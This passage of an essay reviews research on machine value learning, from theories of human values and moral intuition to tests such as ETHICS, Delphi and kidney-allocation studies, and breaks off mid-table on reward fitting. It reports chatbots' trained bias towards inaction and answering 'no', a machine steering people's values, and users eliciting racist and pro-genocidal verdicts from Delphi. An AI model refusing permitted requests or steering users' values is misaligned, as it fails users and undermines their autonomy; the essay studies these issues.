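Finally, people may not have a single reward function. They seem to learn values through several systems, and these may use different reward functions. Several systems can share one reward function, as the model-free and model-based learners on the slide did when both started from the same −10 and +5. But suppose one system gives a woman 3 points for an evening with friends and 1 point for an evening alone with a cake, while another gives 1 and 3. Neither evening is more rewarding for her until somebody decides how much weight each system should get, and that decision is itself a judgement about her values. Butlin adds that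 reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice, in which case people may have no reward functions.

Even a target that passed the test might not be enough for a moral agent, because the test concerns only what is good for the person who holds the values. A factory owner could have nearly everything on the list while underpaying his workers.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

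In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) suggests that human values are concepts that people have come to care about for their own sake. He draws on reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward an agent receives now from value, which is how much reward it can expect from its present situation onwards. He suggests that the brain forms these concepts by grouping situations that have led to reward, and marks each concept with a good or bad feeling that varies with context.

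The two definitions would make an agent behave differently. An agent that served only a woman's reward function could replace her oldest friend with a stranger who was equally good company. One that served her values in Sotala's sense would have to keep the friend, because her feelings are attached to him in particular.

Sotala thinks choices alone are a poor guide to these values. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would get the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats anyway. A machine that learned from their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

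Moral judgements reveal values better on this account. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that most moral judgements are quick intuitions and that people usually find reasons for them afterwards. If so, somebody who condemns incest is directly expressing the bad feeling they attach to the concept.

The theory has gaps. The brain handles wanting and liking separately, so people can crave things they don't enjoy. Sotala focuses on liking because he conjectures that cravings matter less. He also acknowledges that the theory leaves out unemotional moral reasoning, and that the brain may have several reinforcement learning mechanisms, whose interaction he hasn't worked out. Butlin's worry about multiple systems therefore applies here too.

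Learned feelings can also fail Butlin's test. A man whose teachers beat him may hate the idea of study. Judged by his feelings, a life without it would seem good, even if he would have loved learning under better teachers. How far a machine should trust such feelings depends on the experience that produced them.

### Can experience train moral intuition well?

The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, makes an optimistic case for moral intuition. Like Mikhail and Hauser, he compares it to a speaker's sense of grammar, but he thinks people could acquire both through general learning from experience, without an inborn grammar. In his view, moral intuitions summarise a detailed model of people, actions and consequences, most of which the person having the intuition is unaware of.

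Children often go beyond what adults teach them. By the age of three or four, children in many cultures treat hurting someone as worse than breaking a social convention, and they resist hurting people even if an adult in authority makes a rule requiring it. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, often because they don't want animals to suffer.

In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) replies to an earlier version of this case. Greene, a psychologist who helped develop the theory that emotion and reasoning compete in the trolley cases, agrees that intuitions can be sophisticated. But he argues that good intuitions require representative data and a trainer with the right values. A person who learns to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly when ice fishing in Manitoba. She also needs an instructor who knows which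 fish are worth catching. An animal's own sense of reward can act as the trainer. If a rat's favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste, its sense of reward trains it to eat the poison.

A cleverer learning method can't make up for either defect. Greene illustrates this with Railton's own example of a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury, drops her detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. Greene then imagines a prosecutor with an even better feel for juries, who plays on the jurors' racial fears until they convict an innocent man. Both lawyers have highly trained social intuitions, but only the defence lawyer uses them well.

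Greene thinks everyday intuitions about hitting, stealing and breaking promises are fairly reliable, because people have had plenty of relevant experience and feedback. He doubts moral intuitions about unusual cases and disputes between groups.

### The footbridge as a test

The footbridge case is Greene's main example of bad data. People learned their aversion to pushing in a world where pushing usually does harm, but the dilemma stipulates that pushing will produce the best available outcome this time. Greene compares people who trust their aversion here to the rat that keeps pressing the lever when it no longer wants food, and he imagines the rat explaining that it presses out of duty.

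Railton thinks more than habit is involved. If his cellar light stayed broken, he would eventually stop flipping the switch, but philosophers who have studied trolley cases for years still feel that pushing is worse. This isn't strong evidence against habit, because thinking about the footbridge case doesn't give anyone experience of a push that turned out well.

His other evidence comes from polls of his introductory ethics students, which included three new cases:

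- **Beckon:** The bystander beckons to a stranger who can't see the trolley. He steps onto the track, and his body stops it.
- **Wave:** The bystander waves five workers off the track, but a sixth man sees the wave and steps into the trolley's path.
- **Bus:** A suicide bomber runs at the closing doors of a bus. A passenger can push a large man into him, which will kill both of them and save five people on board.

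The students also said whether they would trust a friend more, less or the same after learning what the friend had done.

| Case | Should do it | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |

An aversion to physical force can't explain these answers, because beckoning involves no force, while pushing the man out of the bus does. An objection to using someone as a means doesn't explain them all either, because in another case 90% approved of diverting the trolley onto a loop of track where a man's body would stop it. Railton suggests that the students were imagining what sort of person could bring themselves to do each thing. Although 41% thought it right to push the man off the footbridge, none of them would trust a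 friend more for doing it. Other researchers have found that people who endorse pushing tend to score higher on measures of psychopathy.

These were informal polls with only 33 to 45 answers to each question, and the students saw one another's results during the polling. Greene could also reply that people learn to judge character from ordinary life, in which anyone who pushes strangers off bridges is dangerous. Unrepresentative data would then affect judgements of character as well as acts.

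But unrepresentative data would show only that the intuition is unreliable in this case. To conclude that the verdict is mistaken, one must also believe that the right act is the one with the best outcome, a view Greene holds but many philosophers reject.

If Railton is right, a machine shouldn't treat the footbridge verdict simply as a rule about pushing, because the verdict is partly about human character. People may judge a machine's conduct differently. When Railton first asked whether a self-driving car should swerve into a wall, killing its rider to save five pedestrians, 38% of his students said yes. At the next class, most said they had pictured themselves inside the car. When Railton then repeated the question, 57% said yes, and a week later 63% did. He thinks opinion moved easily because nobody had to wonder about the driver's psychology. A system that learned only from the first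 vote would have learned mainly how students judge the case when they imagine being the rider.

### Disputes between groups

Greene also worries about bad training. People learn their moral views among family, friends and neighbours, who reward agreement. A sensitive learner may notice that doubting climate change, or believing in it, is unpopular where she lives. She can then become well attuned to her neighbours without getting closer to the truth. The same applies to attitudes about abortion, capital punishment and taxes.

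He argues that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. That is true of each conflicting pair if the question has a single right answer. But if a population splits 80 to 20, as few as 20% of its members could be wrong, and the split alone doesn't show which group is wrong.

Railton agrees that people learn from skewed samples of experience, but he doesn't think prejudice comes simply from a built-in hostility to outsiders. Unconscious bias usually favours high-status groups, and members of a despised group often share the bias against themselves. This makes more sense if children learn the social hierarchy around them. If they do, they should be able to unlearn it, and research suggests bias falls when people from different groups work together towards a common goal.

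Railton and Greene both discuss the rapid change in attitudes to gay people. Railton takes it as evidence of how powerful such learning can be, but Greene thinks the case may be unusual. Gay children are born into every kind of family, including those hostile to gay people, whereas white parents with racial prejudices don't unexpectedly find that their child is black. Affection for members of one's own group can therefore correct prejudice against gay people without correcting racial prejudice.

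Shared training also limits how much a machine can learn from collecting more judgements. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a question correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all learned from the same skewed experience and make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, and adding a million more people like them would not improve that. The machine would do better to seek people with different experience, or people whose views changed after they met those affected.

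### Did evolution mislead everyone?

Some errors might be common to all humans. Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on people's values because of their evolutionary origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with the example of a woman who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave her a pill designed to make her believe it. Her belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

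The two premises of the moral version are that natural selection significantly shaped people's values and that it does not track moral truth. If both are true, people's values are unjustified, although some might happen to be correct.

The causal premise is more plausible for some values than for others. Natural selection probably influenced what people find rewarding and how strongly they care about their children. It had much less influence on the details of a rule that a boy infers from being told off four times at nursery. Some philosophers therefore challenge only particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. These local arguments need evidence about only one value, rather than the claim about all values that a global argument requires.

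In defence of the epistemic premise, the philosopher Sharon Street argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped anybody to reproduce. If so, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the values that evolution favoured to match those truths. Eyesight is different, because people who misjudged the edge of a cliff left fewer descendants. One common objection is that the argument proves too much, since similar reasoning would undermine many other beliefs. Another is that evolution could have favoured good values indirectly. If cooperation is good, evolution moved people's values in the right direction by favouring cooperative people, even though it favoured them only because cooperation helped them reproduce. But this reply assumes that cooperation is good, which is the kind of belief that Street's argument calls into question.

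A more radical reply is that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. Explaining where table manners came from doesn't discredit them, because people's attitudes make them correct. Street uses the debunking argument to support such a view. Dale and Saad doubt that it fully protects moral beliefs from debunking. Most such views allow for mistakes, for example by defining moral truth as what people would accept after careful reflection with full information. Suppose a woman believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give this up if she understood the belief's evolutionary origin. On that definition, evidence that her belief has this origin is evidence that it is false. Evolution may also have influenced people's beliefs about what morality is.

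If a global argument succeeded, designers would have no trustworthy values to give a machine. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, wouldn't help, because choosing that goal also rests on a value judgement. But when an argument would overturn much of what a person believes, it can be more reasonable to reject the argument. Local arguments are harder to dismiss this way, and they leave other values that can be used to correct the suspect one.

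Dale and Saad point out that even an unsound argument can change how confident people should be. Suppose a learner is 80% confident that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering does no good. The learner gives a debunking argument a 20% chance of being sound, and should drop to 50% confidence if it is. The learner's overall confidence should then be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, or 74%.

A capable machine might also come across these arguments and change its values. Dale and Saad think it would be impractical to remove every relevant idea from its training data. Teaching it the right response is also difficult, because experts disagree about what that is and most human raters have no training in the subject. They recommend a machine that changes its values too little rather than too much, and that lets people correct it. Its overseers can later correct a machine that is slow to drop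 a prejudice, but they may not get the chance to correct a powerful one that wrongly decides human life has no value.

Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral and philosophical outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. One test would be to give the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, and see whether any of them voted against killing someone for a small gain. Dale and Saad acknowledge that this design suits only situations where doing nothing is fairly safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. The design also depends on the members making different mistakes, which would be hard to ensure if they were all versions of one model.

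### When reasonable people go on disagreeing

Disagreement would remain a problem even if a machine identified the correct moral theory. Rawls argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still reach different views about how to live. The machine might not convince them that it was right, and a powerful machine that acted on its theory anyway would impose it on them. This is a problem of authority, so better evidence about morality can't solve it.

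The best available response to moral disagreement is to look for principles that people can accept for different reasons, and to seek agreement only on the matter at hand. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that talks to patients. One doctor thinks lying is a sin, another thinks it destroys trust, and a third thinks it insults the patient's intelligence. They may never agree on a theory of ethics, but they can agree that the assistant mustn't lie. Some philosophers hope human rights could provide such principles across countries, since many traditions support them for different reasons.

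A learner should therefore look for rules that each of the three doctors could endorse, because the best explanation of all their judgements might be a theory that none of them believed. To find such rules, it has to learn the doctors' reasons and what they could accept, as well as their verdicts.

Agreement of this kind has limits. The doctors may disagree about whether to help a dying patient end her life, and neither helping nor refusing is neutral. They could vote or leave the decision to the patient, but someone would have to defend that procedure to those who disagreed with the result. A society may also agree on something terrible, so people's acceptance of a principle isn't enough to make it just.

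### Values that change

A machine that had learned from the judgements of European merchants in 1750 would probably have accepted slavery. Machines that learn from people today may likewise be learning errors that their grandchildren will find just as obvious. A powerful machine could preserve those errors by acting on them after people have changed their minds.

*Value learning for moral essentialists*, a forum post, proposes that a machine should learn the intuitions and dispositions that lead people to their moral judgements, instead of the rules they currently follow. Such a machine might become an abolitionist if it went back to the 1700s.

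A legal example from Sotala shows how this could work. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height, which would have made every long aeroplane flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A machine that applied only the old rule would have grounded the planes, but one that had learned why people wanted to control their land could have inferred that a plane far overhead took away very little of what they cared about.

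Slavery is a harder case, because its defenders had mostly the same basic dispositions as the abolitionists. In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the same way of learning could widen or narrow a person's concern for others, depending on whom she came to love or hate. A machine that had learned how people form moral judgements would still need the right experiences and a way to tell improvements from other changes.

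There may also be no single final set of values for the machine to predict. Sotala suggests that when one intuition wins a conflict, the losing intuition may weaken and have less influence on the next dilemma. The order in which a person considers dilemmas could then determine the values she ends up with. Sotala sees this as an opportunity for a machine to steer people towards values that are easier to satisfy or more widely shared, provided that the steering is acceptable under their existing values.

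That safeguard is weaker than it looks, because each change alters the values a person uses to decide whether to approve the next one. The woman who wanted a care home might agree to worry a little less about her father each month. After two years she might never visit him, and see nothing wrong with that.

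## Machines trained or tested to match human moral judgements

The simplest way to teach a machine from moral judgements is to train it to predict them. Researchers describe thousands of situations, ask people for verdicts, train a program to predict those verdicts and then test it on new situations. The method needs no theory of what people value and avoids most questions about where their judgements come from. Its success is easy to measure as the share of new verdicts that the program predicts correctly. A good score is much harder to interpret, because a program can match verdicts for reasons that no person would accept.

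### ETHICS and the first tests

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. Its five parts cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday right and wrong. Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the examples, often in sets that differ by only a few words. In one pair, a man sees somebody running for the lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. Other workers then judged the examples again, and the researchers threw out those with much disagreement. The researchers also took longer stories from an internet forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

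In the part on well-being, the program gives each situation a score for how pleasant it would be. The workers had said only which of two situations was better, so training penalises the program whenever its scores fit their ranking badly:

penalty = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(score of better situation − score of worse situation))))

The penalty is 0.13 if the better situation scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Over many pairs, the program learns to score situations in the order the workers ranked them.

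The researchers trained several language models on the examples and gave another, GPT-3, only a few examples in its prompt. They also made a hard test from examples with fewer superficial clues in their wording.

| Program | Average score, ordinary test | Average score, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| BERT-large, trained on ETHICS | 56.1% | 27.7% |
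| ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on ETHICS | 71.0% | 47.9% |

Guessing scores less than 50% overall because three of the five parts give credit only when the program gets every example in a related set right. On the part about everyday right and wrong, where guessing would score 50%, one model scored 90.4% on the ordinary test and 63.4% on the hard one. Much of its apparent moral knowledge was probably familiarity with how workers phrase bad deeds.

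The well-being scores had stranger faults. One model gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. It rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident. The same model scored diverting a train from three people towards one higher than doing nothing. That result is consistent with counting lives, but a program that counted lives would be unlikely to rate everyone's death above a car accident. An agent rewarded with these scores would have dangerous incentives, such as a higher reward for the death of everyone on Earth than for a severe car accident.

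Removing the contentious examples also left the models with limited ability to recognise such cases. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories that had split the forum's voters and tested whether the models' uncertainty distinguished them from the clear cases. Three models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect detection. ALBERT scored lowest, even though it had the highest average on ETHICS, whose verdicts nearly everyone agreed on.

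### Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) applied the method on a larger scale. Its system, Delphi, learned from 1.7 million judgements in four existing collections, including the everyday part of ETHICS. A user types in a situation and gets a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Delphi often handles context well. For example, it classes killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

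*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that Delphi matched people's verdicts on new examples 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for the later GPT-4. The researchers conclude that general training isn't enough and that machines need explicit moral teaching.

Their other results make this less clear. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so much of its shortfall came from not knowing how the workers labelled things. GPT-4 was tested without examples, and its score might also have risen with them. Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on just 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements, so it must have got most of its ability from the language model it was built on.

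Delphi went online in October 2021, and the public has since asked it more than four million questions. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children acceptable but spending $15 billion wasteful. Users got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. Few of the workers who supplied the judgements would have thought to write about a case such as genocide that creates jobs, so Delphi's training data had no similar case.

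The researchers measured Delphi's biases more systematically with about 8,000 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", it disagreed with 0.2% overall. Some of the original errors may therefore have described, fairly accurately, a world in which poor people often can't exercise their rights. Adding judgements about questions Delphi had got wrong to its training data reduced the overall disagreement rate on the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

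Delphi also reflects the mostly educated white Americans who taught it. It classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean and offensive. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites research which found that Delphi's principles fit liberal Western views, with autonomy ranked above community and divinity.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi's verdicts as predictions of what American survey workers would say, and don't endorse them as correct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a system which issues moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. Its predictions can change the judgements they are meant to predict. For example, someone who reads that her plan is "rude" may drop it, and may later tell a researcher that such plans are rude. The objection is stronger now that many people ask general chatbots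 for moral advice, because a chatbot rarely presents its answer as a prediction of what a particular group would say.

### Moral ratings as payoffs

A program that predicts verdicts learns from a finished collection of examples, but an agent that learns by acting has to find out which actions people condemn without doing too many of them. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied whether this is easier for an agent that groups actions the way people do.

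The researchers rewrote 50 situations from ETHICS as actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, and averaged 20 people's ratings of how ethical each was, from 0 to 100. Other people judged how similar the actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs. The agent began without the ratings. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from a random selection of actions and received the chosen action's rating, with a little noise, as its reward. It could choose from only 25 of the actions while learning. The researchers then stopped the learning and had it choose among the other 25.

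An agent can estimate the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones. Suppose it has learned that stealing the quarter is rated 10 and paying for a coffee is rated 80, and it is considering refusing to pay a taxi driver. In a simplified calculation, it averages the known ratings, weighting each by how similar that action is to the new one. Most people would see refusing to pay as a kind of theft, so a human-like agent might give stealing a weight of 0.8 and buying coffee 0.2. Its estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80, or 24. An agent that relies too heavily on the shared word "pay" might use weights of 0.3 and 0.7, which give an estimate of 59. It may have to refuse to pay a driver before it learns that this estimate is wrong.

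Wynn and colleagues took the similarities between actions from 20 language models, which matched people's judgements of similarity to varying degrees. The closer the match, the higher the ratings the agent earned, with a correlation of 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. On the new actions, agents with a closer match also made many fewer choices rated below 50 (a correlation of −0.69). Agreement with people about how the new actions resembled the old ones mattered most, as the researchers' mathematical analysis had predicted.

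The one exception was that, during learning, the closer agents made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14). The researchers found that these were mostly just below 50 and that the closer agents made far fewer extremely bad ones. That is reassuring, but it also shows that whether an agent counts as "safer" can depend heavily on the cutoff for a bad choice.

The evidence on learning speed comes from more than 2,300 simulated runs with invented ratings, in which the researchers gradually corrupted the agent's measure of similarity. The agent took longer to learn as the corruption increased, and beyond a certain point it did worse than an agent that ignored similarity. In another check, an agent that compared only the length of the descriptions made 594 bad choices in 1,000 steps, while one that used people's own similarity judgements made 38.

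The researchers also had nine chatbot models play the game directly, choosing from a written list. Most averaged fewer than one bad choice, and the worst averaged about three. The models of 2020 had struggled with similar examples, but the task was too easy to reveal much about these later ones. Researchers have therefore turned to cases where the considerations conflict.

### Who gets the kidney?

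*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and eight language models choose between two patients who need the same kidney. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3. The human answers came from earlier studies of people with no specified medical training.

In 14 pairs, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When only one of these varied, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less consistent about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer.

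Larger differences appeared when the considerations conflicted. In a second experiment, 289 people compared eight patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank once a month or five times a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People tended to put age first, so they chose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker in the same health. Most of the models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, so age and health mattered only when both patients drank the same amount. People were more flexible, and might choose the older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had had cancer.

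A test that varied one consideration at a time would have missed most of this. A model can match people in counting youth in a patient's favour and heavy drinking against, but still give the kidney to someone they would not choose, because it weighs the two factors differently.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.3% for the models. But the human figure reflects disagreement between different people, whereas the researchers asked each model the same questions repeatedly, and one person asked repeatedly might be just as consistent. The uniformity is a fault mainly if a model is supposed to represent a population, or if hospitals everywhere use the same one.

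Indecision is a better comparison, because one person can be undecided. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often in nearly every pair, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. According to Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, Hosseini thinks people may choose the coin because they don't want to accept responsibility for the outcome. A machine has no such motive, but it would be useful if it could recognise when to leave the decision to somebody else.

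Training made smaller models match people's decisions more closely. The researchers trained the models on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people, and tested them on ten more from each person. The accuracy of one model, Qwen 3, rose from 58.0% to 76.7%. A decision tree, a simple flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the patients, reached 77.6% from the same data, so the language model's knowledge of the world gave it no advantage here.

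When the data included coin flips, the trained models also flipped coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. They had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but not what makes a case hard. Different people may also find different cases hard, and the models could hardly have predicted those differences, since they received no information about who was answering.

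A 2026 Harvard study found a related pattern in "tragic trade-offs", where each option sacrifices something important. Harvard's Ash Center reports that four models all made the same choice in nearly 87% of trials, consistently putting workers' safety above things like environmental protection or vocational training. People in earlier research chose roughly at random. *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) adds that the models rated these dilemmas as very difficult, yet resolved them the same way almost every time. David Kidd, who discusses the findings in it, worries that users will take this for careful deliberation. When a model describes a dilemma as hard, that is poor evidence that its answer could have been different. The pattern doesn't prove that the stated difficulty was meaningless, since a person can also agonise over a choice and make the same one each time.

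### Inaction and the answer "no"

The models' answers can also depend on how they are asked. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who ran the sinking ferry experiments, compared 2024 language models, including GPT-4o, with people. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes the four experiments, which used moral dilemmas and collective action problems, where self-interest conflicts with the common good.

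The first experiment compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 cases. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems and favoured inaction more strongly in the moral dilemmas. The second experiment confirmed this bias towards inaction and found that most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from an internet forum.

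Researchers can separate a model's preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no" by asking about the same choice in two opposite ways. Suppose a model is asked about a vet who experiments on animals. It answers "no" to "Should she quit?" 80% of the time and "no" to "Should she stay?" 60% of the time. It has therefore recommended quitting in 20% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second, an average of 40%. The model leans slightly towards staying but much more towards "no", which makes up 70% of its answers. A survey with only the first question would have recorded an 80% majority for staying.

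The last experiment compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and found that this training probably caused the biases. This is awkward because developers use the same training to bring models closer to human values. A habit of refusing doubtful requests could be part of the explanation. Answering "no" is often right when a user asks for help with something dangerous, but it is no safer than "yes" when a vet asks whether to keep her job.

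The models in the kidney study and in these experiments are several generations behind the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models may have different or weaker biases, so these studies' rankings are less useful than the methods used to produce them.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Even a model that matched people on all these tests might do so for the wrong reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguishes moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The distinction matters in practice because nobody can test a model on every case it will meet. May, who reviewed Nichols's theory of moral rules, is a co-author. His university, UAB, says the team thinks evidence of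 competence would be the best guide to whether a model will perform reliably at scale.

Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to getting such evidence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Language models are trained on many discussions of the trolley cases, so a sensible answer about the footbridge case could be little more than a summary of what philosophers have written.

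Another obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and their importance changes with context. A person's age may matter when allocating a kidney but not when allocating a place in a bus queue. A model that has learned to favour the young could pass every test about kidney allocation and still give the wrong answer about the queue.

The third is pluralism. Companies release the same model in countries with different moral traditions, so agreement with one population's verdicts can't be the standard everywhere. Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand would have been correct in Ohio. A model used globally has to identify which differences between countries should change its answer.

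The roadmap recommends adversarial tests, which look for cases where mere imitation would fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence that the right considerations produce the answers. Two invented cases illustrate both. In one, a man reads his wife's diary while she is in hospital because he wonders what she has written about him. In the other, he reads it because she has phoned to ask him to find the name of a drug that once made her ill. The wording is almost the same, and most writing about reading a spouse's diary is disapproving, so a model that relied on the resemblance would condemn him both times.

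A model could pass this pair after learning only that hospital emergencies excuse acts that would otherwise be wrong. To check, the tester could have the wife ask for a recipe instead of the drug. The verdict shouldn't change, since she has still given permission. The tester could then keep the emergency but have the wife forbid him to open the diary and offer to ring her doctor. If the verdict changes only when her permission does, both here and in similar cases about wallets and gardens, the model is much more likely to be responding to consent. The method is limited in harder cases, where people disagree about which changes should matter.

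### Scoring the reasoning

Most tests have not looked for this kind of evidence. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and finds that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared scenarios. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that the tests also use different definitions of moral competence, which leads to different conclusions about what models can do.

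Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five parts of moral reasoning: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising what information is missing. The models generally did better than ordinary people on the short scenarios that researchers normally use. But several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios, written for the study, that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details.

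The reversal suggests that the usual scenarios make moral judgement much easier for the model by presenting only the relevant facts. The kidney cases, for example, list three facts about each patient, and any reader can tell that these are the ones to weigh. A real transplant file may run to hundreds of pages, and the most important fact could be a nurse's remark that the patient seemed afraid of the brother who had offered a kidney. Models that judge well when given the relevant facts may still fail to find them in such a file.

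*MoReBench*, a 2025 test by Chiu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to 1,000 scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, such as mentioning a particular person's interests. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict their scores on MoReBench. Models also reasoned better within certain forms of utilitarianism and Kantian ethics than within other moral theories.

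Scoring the reasoning gives more information than scoring the verdict, and it can reveal a good verdict that rests on a bad argument. But it doesn't solve the facsimile problem, since a model can imitate an argument as well as a verdict. The written reasoning may also have little influence on the verdict. One way to check is to alter a step in the reasoning, such as deleting the claim that the wife gave permission, and see whether the verdict changes.

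### Would people pass?

People would fail some of these tests too. *A moral Turing test* collected answers to standard dilemmas from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, and found that both the people and the models were more willing to sacrifice someone by impersonal means, such as a switch, than by pushing him. Railton's students changed their minds about the self-driving car after they stopped picturing themselves inside it. If people often reach a verdict first and look for reasons afterwards, as Haidt argues, their explanations are no better evidence of competence than a model's. It seems unfair to demand that a machine reason more consistently than anyone who trained it.

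The reply works against the claim that a single failure proves a model understands nothing about morality. But people don't fail in all the ways models do. The participants in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments had no general tendency to answer "no", and a person who reversed her advice whenever a friend reworded the question would soon lose the friend's trust.

People also have other evidence about one another. Someone who has seen a colleague return extra change and admit mistakes can reasonably expect her to be honest about her expenses, because these kinds of honesty usually go together in people. Nobody knows how closely they go together in a language model. A model's failures can also affect many more people, because one model may advise millions of users who would otherwise have asked friends with different faults.

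Human failures are also a reason against using human verdicts as the standard. People favour inaction in moral dilemmas too, though less strongly than the models did, so a model trained to match them perfectly would keep some of that bias. If its designers corrected the bias, the model would give better advice but score worse on the test.

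## The limits of turning moral judgements into a reward

A program that predicts moral judgements can make serious mistakes without hurting anyone, as long as nothing acts on its predictions. In reward-based value learning, developers turn people's judgements into a score and train an agent to increase it. Errors and omissions in the score can then affect what the agent does.

### From comparisons to a trained agent

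Suppose a widower asks a hospital's AI assistant whether his wife suffered before she died. Her records show that she did. The assistant could tell him the truth (A), gently suggest that he talk to her doctor (B), or assure him that she felt nothing (C). The developer shows people two of these answers at a time and asks which is morally better.

The developer then looks for scores that fit their choices, usually by assuming the Bradley-Terry model:

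P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts an even split. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In practice, a neural network reads each answer and produces its score, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same formula to train their well-being scores.

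In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the network scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### When one score averages several ways of judging

Suppose 60% of the judgements come from applying a rule against lying, which ranks A over B over C. The other 40% come from imagining how the widower will feel, which ranks B over C over A. This mixture could come from two groups of people who judge differently, or from a single group whose members switch between the two ways of judging.

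People choose the truth (A) over each of the other two options 60% of the time, but the referral to the doctor (B) gets the highest score. If people compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Judgements that prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
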